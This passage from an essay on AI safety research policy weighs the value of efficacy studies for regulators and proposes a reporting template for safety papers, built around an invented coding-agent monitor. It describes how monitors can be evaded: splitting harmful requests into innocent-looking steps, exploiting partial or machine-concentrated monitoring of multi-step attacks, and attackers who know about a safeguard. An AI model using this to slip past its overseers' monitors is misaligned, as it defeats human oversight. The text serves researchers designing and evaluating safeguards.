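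This is correct, and we can estimate the value of such a study. Suppose there is a 50% chance that A stops 95% of the harm and a 50% chance that it stops only 20%. A regulator has to choose between requiring A and requiring B, which is known to stop 40%. Either law would produce 90% uptake.

Without a study, the regulator should choose A, whose average efficacy is 57.5%. With a study that gives A's true efficacy, the regulator can choose A if it works and B if it doesn't, which raises the average to 67.5%. At 90% uptake, those 10 extra points of efficacy mean 9 points less harm. If nobody requires either technique and uptake of the chosen one stays at 10%, the same study reduces harm by only 1 point.

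Standard methods in health economics miss this because they assume everyone acts on new research fully and immediately. Heggie and colleagues describe newer methods that compare the value of more research with the value of wider use. For an AI funder, an efficacy study is therefore worth most when a regulator or large company is about to make a decision that could depend on it.

One company's voluntary use can also help justify a requirement. Anthropic says it introduced the ASL-3 protections alone and at a reasonable cost, which makes it harder for another large developer to argue that such protections are impractical. But it also says its uncertainty about whether models had crossed the thresholds weakened the case for asking other companies to act. Even a good efficacy study may not be enough to justify a requirement if nobody can show that the danger is real.

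A law also cannot require a technique that nobody can build yet. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which says that its highest standard for protecting model weights, meant to stop the most capable government hackers, is "currently not possible". In that case, research has to come before any legal requirement, whatever the uptake.

### A reporting template for safety papers

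Most of the calculations above need figures that safety papers often leave out. A paper could report them in a single table. This one uses an invented monitor for coding agents:

| Item | What to report | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | The harm with and without the technique, the margin of error, and the result against attackers who know about it | Stops 90% of 400 harmful actions (87% to 93%), or 65% when attackers know about it |
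| Costs | Computing, delay, lost capability, wrongly blocked requests and engineering time, each separately | 4% more computing, 0.2 seconds per action, no measured loss of capability, 0.3% of harmless actions blocked, six weeks to install |
| Conditions of use | What the developer needs, and what would stop the technique from working | Needs the model's written reasoning and retraining for each new model |
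| Expected coverage | Where the technique can run, and what share of risky use that includes | The company's own coding tools, about 60% of its risky use, but not copies of open-weight models |
| Partial use | Efficacy when the developer applies only some of it | Stops 45% when it reads half of all actions |
| Verification | How an outsider could confirm that it is running | Twenty harmless commands that it should always block |

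This covers some of the same ground as RE-AIM, but authors can fill it in before anyone adopts the technique.

Conditions of use differ even between similar techniques. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, notes that a linear probe takes little compute to run but generally needs retraining for each new model version. A language model prompted to act as a classifier is easy to set up, but it takes more compute to run and can miss a harmful request that someone splits into innocent-looking steps. The forum also describes testing safeguards both separately and together, because safeguards that work alone can fail in combination. A paper should state whether its safeguards were tested separately, together or both.

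Partial use deserves more attention than it usually gets, because efficacy doesn't always fall in proportion. Suppose a monitor recognises 90% of the harmful steps it reads, and the company can afford to read only 20% of all steps. It has an 18% chance of catching an attack that takes one step. For an attack with ten steps, the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − (1 − 0.20 × 0.90)¹⁰ = 0.86, or 86%

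This assumes that the company picks the steps at random and that catching any one of them is soon enough to stop the attack. If it instead reads every step on a fifth of its machines and none on the rest, it catches only about 20% of the ten-step attacks. With either approach, the company could say that it monitors 20% of its agents' activity.

Companies may soon need this information for their own decisions. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. An engineer writing one would need to know how well a safeguard works on the systems the document covers, which a single efficacy figure from a paper can't show.

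A university team won't be able to fill in every row. It has no access to a company's traffic, so its coverage estimate may be little more than a list of products the technique could run on. It should write "not measured" in any row it hasn't measured, so that a funder can see which measurement to pay for next.
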